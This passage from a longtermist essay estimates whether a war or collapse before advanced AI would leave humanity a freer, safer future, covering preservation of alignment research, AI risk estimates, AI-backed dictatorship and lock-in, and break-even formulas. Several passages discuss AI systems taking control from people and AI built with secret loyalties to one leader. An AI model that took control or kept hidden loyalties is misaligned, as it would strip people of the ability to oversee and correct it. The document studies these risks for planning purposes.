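Developing advanced AI a second time would be safer if people could start with what the first civilization had learned. MacAskill expects most of that knowledge to be lost after a collapse. Papers, code and trained models exist almost entirely as digital files. Hard drives keep their data longer than solid-state drives do, but their moving parts fail after decades of disuse. Running an old model also requires working chips, the right operating system and many other programs. Some of those programs won't start without contacting a company's server, which would no longer exist.

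Much of researchers' practical knowledge isn't written down, such as which training methods work and which odd results are warning signs. Rodriguez found that skills such as small-scale farming would probably survive because so many people have them. But very few people work on alignment. With an invented figure of 2,000 alignment researchers, 20 would be left if they died at the same rate as everyone else in Case C, and those survivors would be scattered around the world and looking for food.

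One commenter on MacAskill's essay argued that a drive's lifetime matters little if people keep copying the files to new ones, much as genes outlast bodies. Copying works only while somebody can still make drives, so the argument is more convincing for Case B, where some industry might survive, than for Case C. Another commenter thought that superintelligent systems would run for the first couple of decades after a setback and could help people preserve those systems. A third thought the central technical ideas would fit in a small book, although its readers would have a lot of work to do.

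Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at Forethought, argued that a later society would search very hard for whatever remained. Historians would be fascinated by a more advanced civilization that had vanished. Investors would have an even stronger motive, since anyone who learned which technologies had succeeded, and in what order, could get rich. By the time this society was close to building advanced AI, it would have good tools for reading damaged drives. Even if it recovered no technical details, it would know that somebody had built something like advanced AI before. Putz expected that knowledge to change politics radically and perhaps make the problem easier.

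Putz is most persuasive about that last kind of knowledge. People could learn what happened from printed books and ruined data centres, even if no drive still worked. His argument is weaker for technical knowledge, because no amount of effort can recover completely decayed data or a dead researcher's judgment. The profit motive also favours making AI powerful over making it safe. Putz himself notes that investment in AI might come earlier the second time, since everyone would know it had paid off, and that progress might be even faster than today.

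The outcome may therefore depend on which knowledge survives. One commenter suggested that it would be worst to remember how to build powerful AI and forget how to align it, but then had doubts, since knowing how to build such systems would also make it easier to do useful safety research on them. The legal scholar Peter Salib distinguished retaining alignment knowledge from rediscovering it. Several current alignment methods, including some that reward a model for good behaviour, closely resemble the methods that make it capable, so a society that rediscovered one set of methods might well rediscover the other. This would help most if today's methods work on superintelligence, which Salib says is uncertain.

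A few people want to preserve the knowledge deliberately. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes copying alignment research onto several materials, whose rough lifetimes are listed below.

| Material | Lifetime | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compact discs | Perhaps 50 years | Might decay before anyone could make a player |
| Durable archival tape | 200 to 2,000 years or more | May not yet be on sale |
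| Good paper, kept dry | 500 years or more | Depends on the paper and ink |
| The Arctic World Archive | 1,000 years or more | Hard to reach |
| Microsoft's etched glass | 10,000 years or more | Needs advanced equipment to read |

The proposal is to send "alignment backup kits" to people around the world, so that no single fire or war could destroy every kit, and to set up havens where researchers could continue their work, stocked with food and close to farmland or fishing grounds. One reader warned that a refuge for selected people would look like a film villain's project. Paper archives are cheap and could help a great deal if alignment depends on a few ideas that fit in books, but much less if the necessary skill comes from practice with large models. Havens cost far more, and a few dozen researchers without computers could do only the theoretical part of the work.

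### Could the later attempt be safer?

Whether an early war increases the danger from AI depends on how p₂ compares with p₁. One reader of the archive proposal thought that a nuclear war or plague might improve the odds. The reader argued that building AI takes much more money than studying its safety, so a poorer world would lose more AI development than safety research. A smaller population might also run fewer AI projects and feel less pressure to race. Another reader asked whether someone who believed this might try to cause such a disaster.

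The economic argument is weak over a long recovery. A society without industry could hardly support researchers, and by the time it could build advanced AI, it would be rich enough to race again. It is hard to say whether it would be more careful. MacAskill doubts that memory helps much, because the 1918 influenza didn't seem to prepare the world for Covid-19. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that vaccines arrived very quickly and that the response would probably have been worse without earlier pandemics. The vaccine example shows that experience can improve a society's tools, but it is weaker evidence that rivals would hold back from a technology each of them wants.

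The estimates of e and r show how much safer the later attempt would need to be. Suppose the first attempt, which the war interrupted, carried a 17% risk, leaving humanity an 83% chance of surviving AI without a war. After Case B, the middle estimates give humanity about a 94.5% chance of surviving and rebuilding, so the later attempt would need a risk below about 12% to restore the original 83%. After Case C, humanity's chance of surviving AI would be lower than before even if the later attempt carried no risk. If the first attempt instead carried a 60% risk, a later risk of 58% would be enough to break even after Case B. These figures do not account for the billions of people who would die in the war.

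### MacAskill's argument for unipolar outcomes

MacAskill calls Sisyphus risk a "modest" argument for concentrating power after superintelligence. When several states and AI systems are powerful, a devastating war or a race to build biological weapons could start in more ways. A single, broadly trusted coalition could dismantle dangerous arsenals and coordinate protection against disease, which would lower q. He acknowledges that a cruel or incompetent ruler with that much power would be terrifying, and says the argument isn't enough to decide how the world should be governed.

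Suppose q is 20% in a multipolar world and 5% in a unipolar one, with p at 17% in both. The multipolar world then has about 2.1 points more Sisyphus risk (0.83 × 0.17 × 0.15). If concentrating power made a permanent dictatorship even 3 points more likely, that would outweigh the reduction in Sisyphus risk. These values of q are invented, but q would have to differ enormously between the two worlds for Sisyphus risk to determine which is preferable.

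Salib objected that trying to create a unipolar world could cause the setback. If one country seemed about to gain control of the future, nuclear-armed rivals would have a strong incentive to attack first. They might attack even if they believed its AI was benevolent, because their leaders would rather keep their own power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage such a project for much the same reason. MacAskill's argument compares two worlds that already exist, so it leaves out the danger of moving from one to the other.

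Another commenter doubted that a unipolar world would be more stable even once it existed. Rulers may treat their subjects better when they need support against foreign enemies, so a world government with no rivals might exploit people and provoke unrest. A single dominant AI might also be more likely to turn against people, whereas competing AI systems might value humans as partners. Both ideas are speculative, and the second also depends on people having something useful to offer, which becomes less likely as AI systems improve.

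### A range of x

Estimates of the danger from AI differ so widely that they affect x more than anything known about the survivors. For a world with AI able to replace human labour, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 1% chance of extinction from superforecasters and 6% from experts. These forecasts leave out futures in which people survive under the permanent control of AI. Ord gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number and, in April 2024, as putting the existential threat at more than 50%.

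The values below are judgments based on these figures, and they assume that the survivors have regained today's technology.

| x | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| War before anyone has made advanced AI safe, any case | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| War afterwards, Case A | 0.1% | 2% | 15% |
| War afterwards, Cases B and C | 0.5% | 8% | 40% |

The chain uses the first row because a war among rivals who are still racing would probably come before anyone had made AI safe. The middle value is somewhat above Ord's 10% because his figure allows for no such AI arriving within the century and excludes plagues that people design with AI. All three cases share this row because each could have large effects on the risk in both directions. After Case A, the experts would still be alive, but the frightened governments that had just fought each other would also remain. After Case C, the old rivalries might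 be gone, along with nearly everything people had learned about alignment.

The values for a later war are lower mainly because people would already have survived advanced AI once. Case A has the lowest value because safe systems would probably still be running in countries that had stayed out of the war, so there might be no second passage. For Cases B and C, the middle estimate lies between the 4.7% from the mixed example and the 17% expected if survival were pure luck.

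A rebuilt civilization could also suffer another setback after surviving AI. If x is 15% and there is a 10% chance of a setback each time civilization survives AI, applying the formula repeatedly gives an eventual risk of about 16.4%. This increase is small compared with the disagreement about x.

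## Would the rebuilt world be free to change course?

The last factor in the chain is c, the chance that people who have regained today's technology and survived advanced AI can still choose their own course. To judge whether risking a war to avoid a worldwide AI-backed dictatorship could be worthwhile, we also need u, the chance that people under such a dictatorship ever regain their freedom. Here, a dictatorship means that a ruler or small group controls the leading AI, and nobody inside or outside has an obvious way to remove them. If we defined it as one that nobody could reverse, u would be zero by definition. The dictatorship's fall counts only if freedom follows, because one tyrant often replaces another.

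### How a war could end in tyranny

The simplest way a war could leave the world unable to change course is for one side to win. A country whose data centres, drones and robot factories survived could rule its ruined enemies with very few occupying troops. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that even without a war, whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. A war would make this easier by destroying rivals. Much would then depend on whose orders the AI followed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers autocracy likely in practice if a company builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) and makes it loyal to the chief executive. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

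The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argued that modern communications would spread a breakthrough in AI before its discoverer could reorganise world politics. His objection is reasonable in peacetime but weaker after a war, because countries without chip factories couldn't use a stolen design.

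Governments also take emergency powers in a war, and some keep them afterwards. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, then voted Churchill out within weeks of Germany's surrender. But martial law in Taiwan lasted 38 years, and Syria's state of emergency lasted just over 48. After Case B, the emergency would be real and long. For years, officials would decide who got food, and they could punish critics by withholding it. Caplan argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can save the world from a grave danger. A reader of the blog Econlib later summarised his view of war as an effective way for rulers to justify repression at home.

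One protection is to give every emergency law an expiry date. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends this for any major institution created around the arrival of AGI, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that all laws should lapse after 19 years. It also describes Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with an interim agreement, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project, and negotiated a permanent one several years later. But an expiry date works only if somebody can make the government obey it, so parliaments and courts would have to survive the war.

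Hunger and fear can also change what people want from their rulers. During the Black Death, mobs in many European towns accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them. After Case C, thousands of isolated communities might develop separately, and those most willing to conquer their neighbours could spread their way of life furthest. But scarcity doesn't always make societies crueller. The same plague strengthened the position of English labourers and helped weaken serfdom in England, while landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries.

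A tyranny that begins in the aftermath lowers c only if it, or something like it, lasts until people have advanced AI again. In Case A, that could take a few years. In Case C, the average wait for recovery is about a thousand years by the earlier section's middle estimate, far longer than most regimes have lasted. A warlord's rule over a few farming villages would probably be forgotten by then. Surviving computers wouldn't help him much, because they would wear out within decades.

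### What people learned from 1945

The years after 1945 are the best evidence that more freedom can follow a terrible war. Japan gave women the vote in 1945, and its new constitution renounced war. In 1948, the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partly in response to Nazi crimes. West Germany adopted a democratic constitution in 1949.

However, the same war brought dictatorship to much of eastern Europe, where the Soviet army had arrived first, and those regimes lasted for more than forty years. The First World War also created several new democracies in central and eastern Europe, but most had become dictatorships by 1939. So we can't assume that people who survive a great war will want freedom and get it. In 1945 much depended on which armies occupied which countries, and powerful democracies were among the winners. Case A would probably leave several democracies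 able to influence the peace, while Case B might leave none able to do more than feed its own people.

A shock may still make people more cautious. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although several nuclear-armed countries have fought wars. Governments were much less cautious about building the weapons, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. If survivors of an AI war learned a similar lesson, they might hesitate to use AI against each other but continue to develop it.

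Caution could also push them towards the outcome that supporters of a multipolar world fear most. After a war among many AI powers, the obvious lesson would be that many powers should never hold such weapons again, and the obvious remedy would be a world government. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example of how this could be a mistake. In it, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk that terrorists kill everyone this century, but would also permanently reduce the value of the future by 5% through greater authoritarian control and less diversity. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, and with it, 95%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that people can give up too much freedom even when the danger is real. It also shows a limit of c, which leaves out partial losses like this one because it is based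 on futures being either free or closed.

### Better values, worse values or the same ones

People who worry about collapse also disagree about whether a rebuilt civilization would have better values than ours. One way to think about this is to imagine rerunning the last few thousand years of history many times. If today's values are typical of the results, a rerun should on average produce values about as good as ours.

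Pessimists think we were lucky to end up with our current values. Most past societies accepted slavery or conquest, and if a few events had gone differently, fascist or communist empires might have ruled most of the world. If our values are better than those in 90% of possible histories, a random rerun has only a 10% chance of improving on them. Optimists answer that survivors would probably remember that slavery had been abolished and that women had governed countries, even if they had lost the institutions that made those changes last. Moral progress would then start from a better point than it did the first time.

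The optimists' argument is much stronger for Case B than for Case C, because billions of survivors would still include teachers, judges and former voters. In Case C, a thousand years could pass before industry returned, and many beliefs can change in that time. The argument from luck also has a weakness, because nobody can observe the other histories. People also judge those histories by today's values, which makes nearly any different values look worse. A society that had always refused to eat animals, for example, might consider our history unlucky.

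None of this directly gives a value for c, because a society can have bad values and still be free to improve them. Britain in 1780 traded in slaves, but it also had newspapers, petitions and a parliament, which campaigners used to get the trade banned in 1807. The value of c depends on whether people can criticise the way they live and act on the criticism. A collapse that destroyed that habit would be worse than one that revived some old prejudices.

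### When advanced AI returns

Even survivors who kept their freedom through the war and the rebuilding could lose it when they built advanced AI. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that democracies could turn autocratic once governments no longer needed people's labour for their economies or armies. It describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize control. The group might have systems that obey only one leader, build secret loyalties into systems that everyone uses, or keep the best military planning and hacking tools for itself.

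A rebuilt country could lose the power to change course without a coup, even while following its constitution in every visible respect. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar doubts whether checks and balances designed for human speeds would still work if a small elite had vast numbers of AI workers. Elections might continue without affecting anything important.

This is a serious problem for the preference for chaos over dictatorship. People who would risk a war to avoid an AI-backed dictatorship would usually be postponing that danger, not ending it. If the original civilization had a 30% chance of ending up under such a dictatorship, and nothing relevant changed, the rebuilt one would have a 30% chance too. We can therefore split c into two parts:

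c = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here *a* is the chance that the war leads to a tyranny that lasts until AI returns, and *b* is the chance that AI creates a lasting tyranny if people are still free when it returns.

### Why an AI-backed dictatorship might last

Every dictator so far has needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, workers can strike, and officials can plot. Even a ruler whom nobody dares to oppose eventually dies. AI could remove each of these limits by replacing the soldiers and workers, watching the officials, and preserving the ruler's wishes after death.

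*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) was the first detailed argument that AGI could make a regime practically permanent. It claims that AGI would allow people to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years. The paper addresses whether this would be feasible, not how likely it is.

Founders would first need to record what they wanted. A written constitution leaves later generations to argue about what it means, but an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders could rule on cases they had never considered. The regime could keep the AI's files intact by storing copies in many places and comparing them to correct errors.

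The AI would also have to stay loyal while it learned about a changing world. The regime could keep an untouched copy of the original system and consult it before every important decision. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The regime could also take a majority vote among many copies, or forbid research that might change the AI's values. If these measures failed, it could stop technological progress so that its systems rarely faced anything new.

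Finally, nobody else could be strong enough to interfere. A regime that dominated the world's economy could build enough loyal machines to far outnumber its opponents. It would only need to watch them closely enough to stop them from building an army, a weapon of mass destruction or a spacecraft to escape in.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving information and preventing interference are solid. They are less certain that AI would stay loyal, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They also assume somebody has solved alignment. If nobody has, AI systems may take control from the dictator as well, an outcome included in the chain's x term.

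*Persistent Path-Dependence* adds ways to remove the people who might one day want change. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime might design its citizens, both artificial and biological, to approve of it, and would then hardly need surveillance. MacAskill doesn't think such a future is certain. He expects events this century to settle only about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future will be.

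### Succession and the importance of free neighbours

Caplan's chapter helps explain which of these technologies matter most. Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors then loosened the system. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng moved China towards markets, and Gorbachev's reforms got out of control. Caplan argues that these changes happened because new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the suffering the system caused. He rejects poor performance as the cause, because communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

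He thinks they lost their conviction largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state could shut out such comparisons, but it would then fall behind in technology and might eventually be conquered. A worldwide state would not face this choice, because it could stagnate for centuries without any outsider overtaking it.

This is why Caplan doubts that better surveillance would add much. He thinks a few thousand arrests a year were enough to keep a whole country afraid, and that the real threat came from secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worried more about brain scans that could expose those doubters, or medicine that kept the dictator alive. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that suggests life extension would matter less. It found that the average dictator would stay in power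 only about four years longer if nobody aged. These views are compatible, because the average includes many rulers who, unlike Stalin, were weak and would soon have been overthrown by their colleagues. But if AI replaced the disloyal colleagues, ageing might become the main limit on a dictator's rule, and removing it would then matter much more.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. These are an economist's guesses from 2008, and they combine the chance that such a regime arises with the chance that it lasts, so we can't read u from them. But the 250-fold difference shows how much he relies on free countries to undermine totalitarian ones.

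Having several countries doesn't help if all of them are unfree. Caplan discusses George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight each other forever and no one can see a better way of life. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that if defence became much easier than attack, each country could keep its own regime indefinitely. A rebuilt world with many AI powers could therefore lose the freedom to change course without ever becoming unipolar.

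### Reasons to doubt that it would last

Today's AI gives dictators less control than the theory implies. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a regime that can see everything still needs people to carry out its orders, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe a tradeoff in predicting who will rebel. A regime that sets a lower threshold for calling someone dangerous catches more plotters but also accuses more innocent people.

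An AI that searches for plotters could falsely accuse a huge number of people. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 10,000 plotters, and its AI detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 plotters and about a million innocent people. Arresting them all would create new enemies, and ignoring them would let the plotters go free. This is a serious problem for a government that depends on human police, but much less of one for a regime whose machines could easily follow a million people and would never refuse an order.

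Factions are a more lasting difficulty. If twenty people jointly control the AI, they have to agree on what it should do, and each has reason to fear that another will secretly make it loyal to himself. Dictators also make mistakes because they often promote loyal subordinates over competent ones and then hear only good news. AI advisers could tell a ruler the truth, but a vain ruler might train them to flatter him. A serious error in software that ran the army, the police and the food supply could bring down the regime, and perhaps much of civilization too.

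The ruler might also change their mind. In the most durable arrangement, AI would enforce goals that even the founder couldn't alter, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want that. A dictator who kept the power to change the rules would leave the future dependent on one mind, possibly for thousands of years, and might eventually grow bored or generous. That gives some hope, but a dictator who could edit their own mind could also remove their doubts. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that self-modification and newly designed beings would make society less stable. That could well be true where many people modify themselves in different directions, but a dictator could forbid everyone else from doing so.

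Even when a ruler falls, people may not become free. American forces removed Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela in a raid in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) judged it too early to say where that would lead. Under a worldwide regime, there would be no foreign country to remove the ruler.

A simple formula shows what permanence would require. If a regime had a constant 2% chance of falling each year, it would have a 13% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting five. To last forever, it would have to keep becoming safer. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it could do this gradually, first securing itself for a few decades and then using that time to prepare for the next few centuries. If the yearly chance of falling starts at h and halves every T years, the chance that the regime ever falls is about

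1 − exp(−1.44 × h × T)

A regime whose risk of falling starts at 2% a year has a 76% chance of falling eventually if that risk halves every 50 years, but only a 13% chance if it halves every five. People under such a regime would therefore have their best chance of escape in its early years.

### Would it be worse than extinction?

Caplan ends his chapter by suggesting that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction." He notes that totalitarianism rarely kills most people. Even under the Khmer Rouge, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, three-quarters of Cambodians survived its three years of rule. He fears the endless repetition of the cruelty that Orwell described. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also says that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse.

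The claim is plausible if people spend their lives in terror, but an AI-backed dictatorship might not resemble Stalin's. Caplan himself says that drugs or genetic engineering could make people so docile that the regime would not need brutality. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that the value of life under a permanent dictator could range from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. Someone might find a world of contented, obedient people deeply wrong and still think it better than no people. So u, the likelihood of escape, doesn't measure how bad it would be to remain.

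### What an open choice is worth

The preference for chaos depends on option value, and an option is valuable only if the people who later hold it are able and willing to choose well. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people in the future might fail to discover what is good, or discover it and not care. They might also know what they ought to do but be unable to do it because of earlier decisions. A dictator might even avoid learning more about morality if he suspected it would change his mind.

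*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the optimistic argument that in a much richer future, even people with only a slight wish to do good might spend nearly everything on it. The argument is that each extra luxury gives a very rich person less satisfaction than the last, while each extra gift to a good cause may seem just as valuable as the one before. But people can be sincerely wrong about what is good, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their god. Some selfish desires, such as wanting to live as long as possible, can also never be fully satisfied.

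Option value is weakest in the worlds where people need it most. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, decent people tend to gain power, and any advanced civilization has a 90% chance of choosing well. In the other, ruthless people tend to gain power, and the chance is 10%. On average, a civilization has a 50% chance of choosing well. But if the first civilization was heading for tyranny, there is a 90% chance that we live in the ruthless kind of world, so the rebuilt civilization's chance of choosing well is only 18% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1).

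The strength of this objection depends on why the first civilization went wrong. If the cause was human nature, or the advantage that ruthless people have in any race for power, survivors would probably fail for the same reason. If it was an accident, such as which company happened to build AGI first, a second attempt would be nearly independent of the first, and its chance of success would stay close to 50%. People who want to keep the option open therefore need to believe that much of history depends on such accidents. The argument from luck about our own values relies on the same belief, so anyone who expects a second attempt to be independent should also accept that it could turn out worse than what we have now.

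### Ranges for c and u

For the middle estimate of c, I assume the chance that the war's aftermath produces a tyranny lasting until AI returns is 10% in Case A, 20% in Case B and 5% in Case C. It is lowest in Case C because the tyranny would have to last so long. I assume the chance that AI later creates a lasting tyranny is 30% in Case A, 35% in Case B and 40% in Case C. It is highest in Case C because the first region to rebuild industry might have no equals, as European empires had few in the nineteenth century, and because nobody can predict that region's values.

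| c | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| Case B | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Case C | 20% | 55% | 85% |

The low estimates assume that AI strongly favours whoever gets ahead, and the high ones assume that many countries remain free and watch each other closely. These estimates cover only whether people can choose. The chance that they can choose and also choose well is c multiplied by a further probability, which could be as low as the 18% in the example.

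The inputs for u are the regime's initial yearly chance of falling, how quickly that chance declines, and the chance that freedom follows. The middle value for the initial chance is 2% a year. If it stayed constant, a regime would last 50 years on average, compared with the Soviet Union's 69.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of falling at the start | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| Years for that chance to halve | 5 | 20 | 50 |
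| Chance that the regime ever falls | 4% | 44% | 94% |
| Chance that freedom follows | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 |
| **u** | **1%** | **20%** | **60%** |

The low estimate is for a regime that has already automated its army and economy and soon perfects its AI. The high estimate is for one that still depends on human officials for decades, as a dictatorship would if it arose before AGI was fully reliable. Any free country strong enough to survive outside the regime would raise u considerably, since its people could shelter dissidents and its prosperity could lead the rulers' children to doubt the system.

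## Weighing the open future against the dead

Let O be the chance that people have an open future after a catastrophe. It is the product of the four factors in the chain:

O = (1 − e) × r × (1 − x) × c

For Case B, suppose that e is 1%, r is 95%, x is 15% and c is 70%. Then

O = 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70 ≈ 56%

If this war happened 100 times, everyone would die in about one case. In five, the survivors would never regain today's technology. In 14, they would regain it and then suffer an existential catastrophe from advanced AI. In 24, they would survive AI but live under a lasting tyranny, and in the remaining 56 they would be free to choose their course. In all 100 cases, about 60% of humanity would have died in the war and its aftermath.

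This example uses a more optimistic figure for freedom than the middle estimate for Case B, which puts c at 50%. With the middle estimates for all four factors, O is about 40%. The table gives O for all three cases. The low column combines the worst estimate for each factor, and the high column combines the best.

| | Share killed | O, low | O, middle | O, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1% | 13% | 54% | 88% |
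| Case B | 60% | 8% | 40% | 83% |
| Case C | 99% | 3% | 38% | 82% |

All four factors would be at their worst together only if they had a common cause, such as a hostile AI that was still running. Another problem is that Cases B and C have almost the same O in the middle column, although about three billion more people die in Case C. O measures what happens to the survivors but doesn't count them.

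### Which value matters most

The next table starts from the 56% example and changes one value at a time, using the low and high estimates for Case B.

| Value changed | From worst to best | O |
|---|---|---|
| e | 5% to 0.05% | 54% to 56% |
| r | 80% to 99.5% | 47% to 59% |
| x | 50% to 2% | 33% to 65% |
| c | 20% to 85% | 16% to 68% |

The result depends most on c and hardly at all on the chance of extinction. The evidence for c is also the weakest, because researchers know far more about soot and crop yields than about whether a rebuilt world would be free. r matters more in Case C, where raising it from 45% to 99% raises O from 20% to 44%, but c still has the largest effect there.

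It is easy to count the same loss under both x, which includes AI taking control for good, and c, which includes people ruling through obedient AI. Suppose x is 50%, and in all of those catastrophes AI keeps people alive but powerless. Of 100 rebuilt civilizations, 50 avoid this, and if c is 70%, 35 of those 50 are free. Someone who saw that only 35 of the 100 were free might set c at 35% and multiply it by the 50% that avoided catastrophe, getting 17.5% instead of the correct 35%.

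### When the two worlds are equally likely to stay open

Let w be the chance of a Case B war in a diffuse world, and L the chance of a lasting dictatorship in a concentrated one. Assume that each world otherwise keeps its future open. The diffuse world loses its open future if the war happens and the survivors don't regain one, which has a chance of w(1 − O). The concentrated world loses it if a dictatorship arises and people never escape, which has a chance of L(1 − u). The two worlds keep the future open equally often when

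w(1 − O) = L(1 − u)

With w at 20%, O at 56% and u at 5%,

L = 0.20 × 0.44 / 0.95 ≈ 9%

The diffuse world is more likely than the concentrated one to keep the future open if the chance of a lasting dictatorship in the concentrated world is above 9%, and less likely if it is below 9%. With these values of O and u, the break-even L is a little under half of w, so it would be about 5% for someone who thinks war is 10% likely.

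The equation leaves out the deaths in the war itself. A 20% chance of losing 60% of humanity is an expected loss of 12%, or about a billion people. Two worlds that are equal by this equation could therefore differ by that many expected deaths.

It has other omissions too, and the table shows how some of them would change the break-even L. All the values are illustrative.

| Change to the example | Break-even L |
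|---|---|
| No change | 9% |
| A 5% chance of the same war in a concentrated world | 7% |
| A 15% AI risk in every future, with or without war | 7% |
| u of 20% instead of 5% | 11% |
| c of 50% instead of 70% | 13% |
| A 10% chance that a diffuse world at peace slides into lasting dictatorship | 17% |

Wars in a concentrated world could include a civil war within the ruling coalition, or an attack by rivals trying to stop the coalition from forming. The change to AI risk is needed because the basic equation includes the risk from advanced AI for survivors of a war but not for people who avoided the war. The last change has the largest effect, because if a diffuse world can become a dictatorship without a war, diffusion protects freedom much less than the basic equation implies.

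Dictators also kill people. If L were 9% and the regime killed a quarter of its subjects, as the Khmer Rouge did, expected deaths in the concentrated world would rise by about 2% of humanity. That is much less than the 12% from the war.

### Parfit's comparison

To decide how much those deaths should count, we need a view about the value of future people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between the first two was greater than the difference between the last two, but he thought the difference between the last two was greater.

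Parfit's reason was that civilization could have a long future. It began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion. If survivors could rebuild, killing the last 1% would prevent nearly all of civilized history. Case C is almost identical to his war that kills 99% of people.

His argument assumes that the population would recover, which doesn't follow from the recovery of technology. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested this assumption with three models of how many children people have. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so it grows back after any disaster that leaves survivors. In a model where social norms determine family size, it probably doesn't grow back. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists use to study modern birth rates, parents respond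 to wages and the cost of raising children, and a disaster can permanently reduce the population by a larger share than it killed.

If the population stayed at 1% of its former level forever, a war that killed 99% would also prevent 99% of future lives. Killing the survivors would then prevent only the remaining 1%, so Parfit's ranking would reverse. Alexandrie adds that none of the three models implies recovery after a disaster that destroys people, machines and natural resources in equal proportion.

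These models are less worrying for Case C than they seem. Survivors who went back to farming would live much as people did when populations grew until food ran short, so the Malthusian model would probably describe them best, at least until they industrialized again. The population may be less likely to grow back after a mild catastrophe that leaves modern life and its low birth rates intact. Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about their estimates.

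### If future lives dominate

According to the total view in ethics, more well-being makes a world better, no matter when people live. Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

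To include deaths in the comparison, let V be the value of an open future, measured so that 1 stands for the lives of everyone alive today. Let D be the share of humanity that the war kills. If we treat a closed future as worthless, the break-even becomes

L = (w(1 − O) + wD/V) / (1 − u)

Using Bostrom's figure, V is about 1.2 million, and the billion expected deaths raise the break-even L by only about a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Someone who accepted that figure would prefer the diffuse world if dictatorship were even very slightly more likely than 9%.

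But under the total view, a closed future can still have value, because well-being counts and billions of people might live fairly happily under a permanent dictator. The table leaves out deaths and varies only the value of a future under lasting tyranny, including a tyranny that follows the war. An open future is worth 1 and extinction 0.

| Value of an unfree future | Break-even L |
|---|---|
| −1 (much worse than extinction) | 7% |
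| 0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 47% |

If people under the dictatorship live nearly as well as free people, the total view strongly favours concentration, because war can lead to extinction or permanent collapse while the dictatorship keeps people alive. Caring about the far future therefore justifies preferring chaos only if we also believe that life in an unfree future would be much worse.

### Thorstad's challenges

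The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the future is as valuable as these numbers suggest, even on the total view. His *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. (This r is not the chance of recovery.) The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk to humanity is 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%. So people who think humanity is in great danger should expect a short future and have less reason to value it above everything else.

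Thorstad also shows that reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in this model, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. The value rises if later centuries are better than ours. Under the generous assumption that a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, the same reduction is worth about 50,000 centuries when the risk is 0.2% but only 4.5 when it is 20%, so pessimism about risk still lowers the value.

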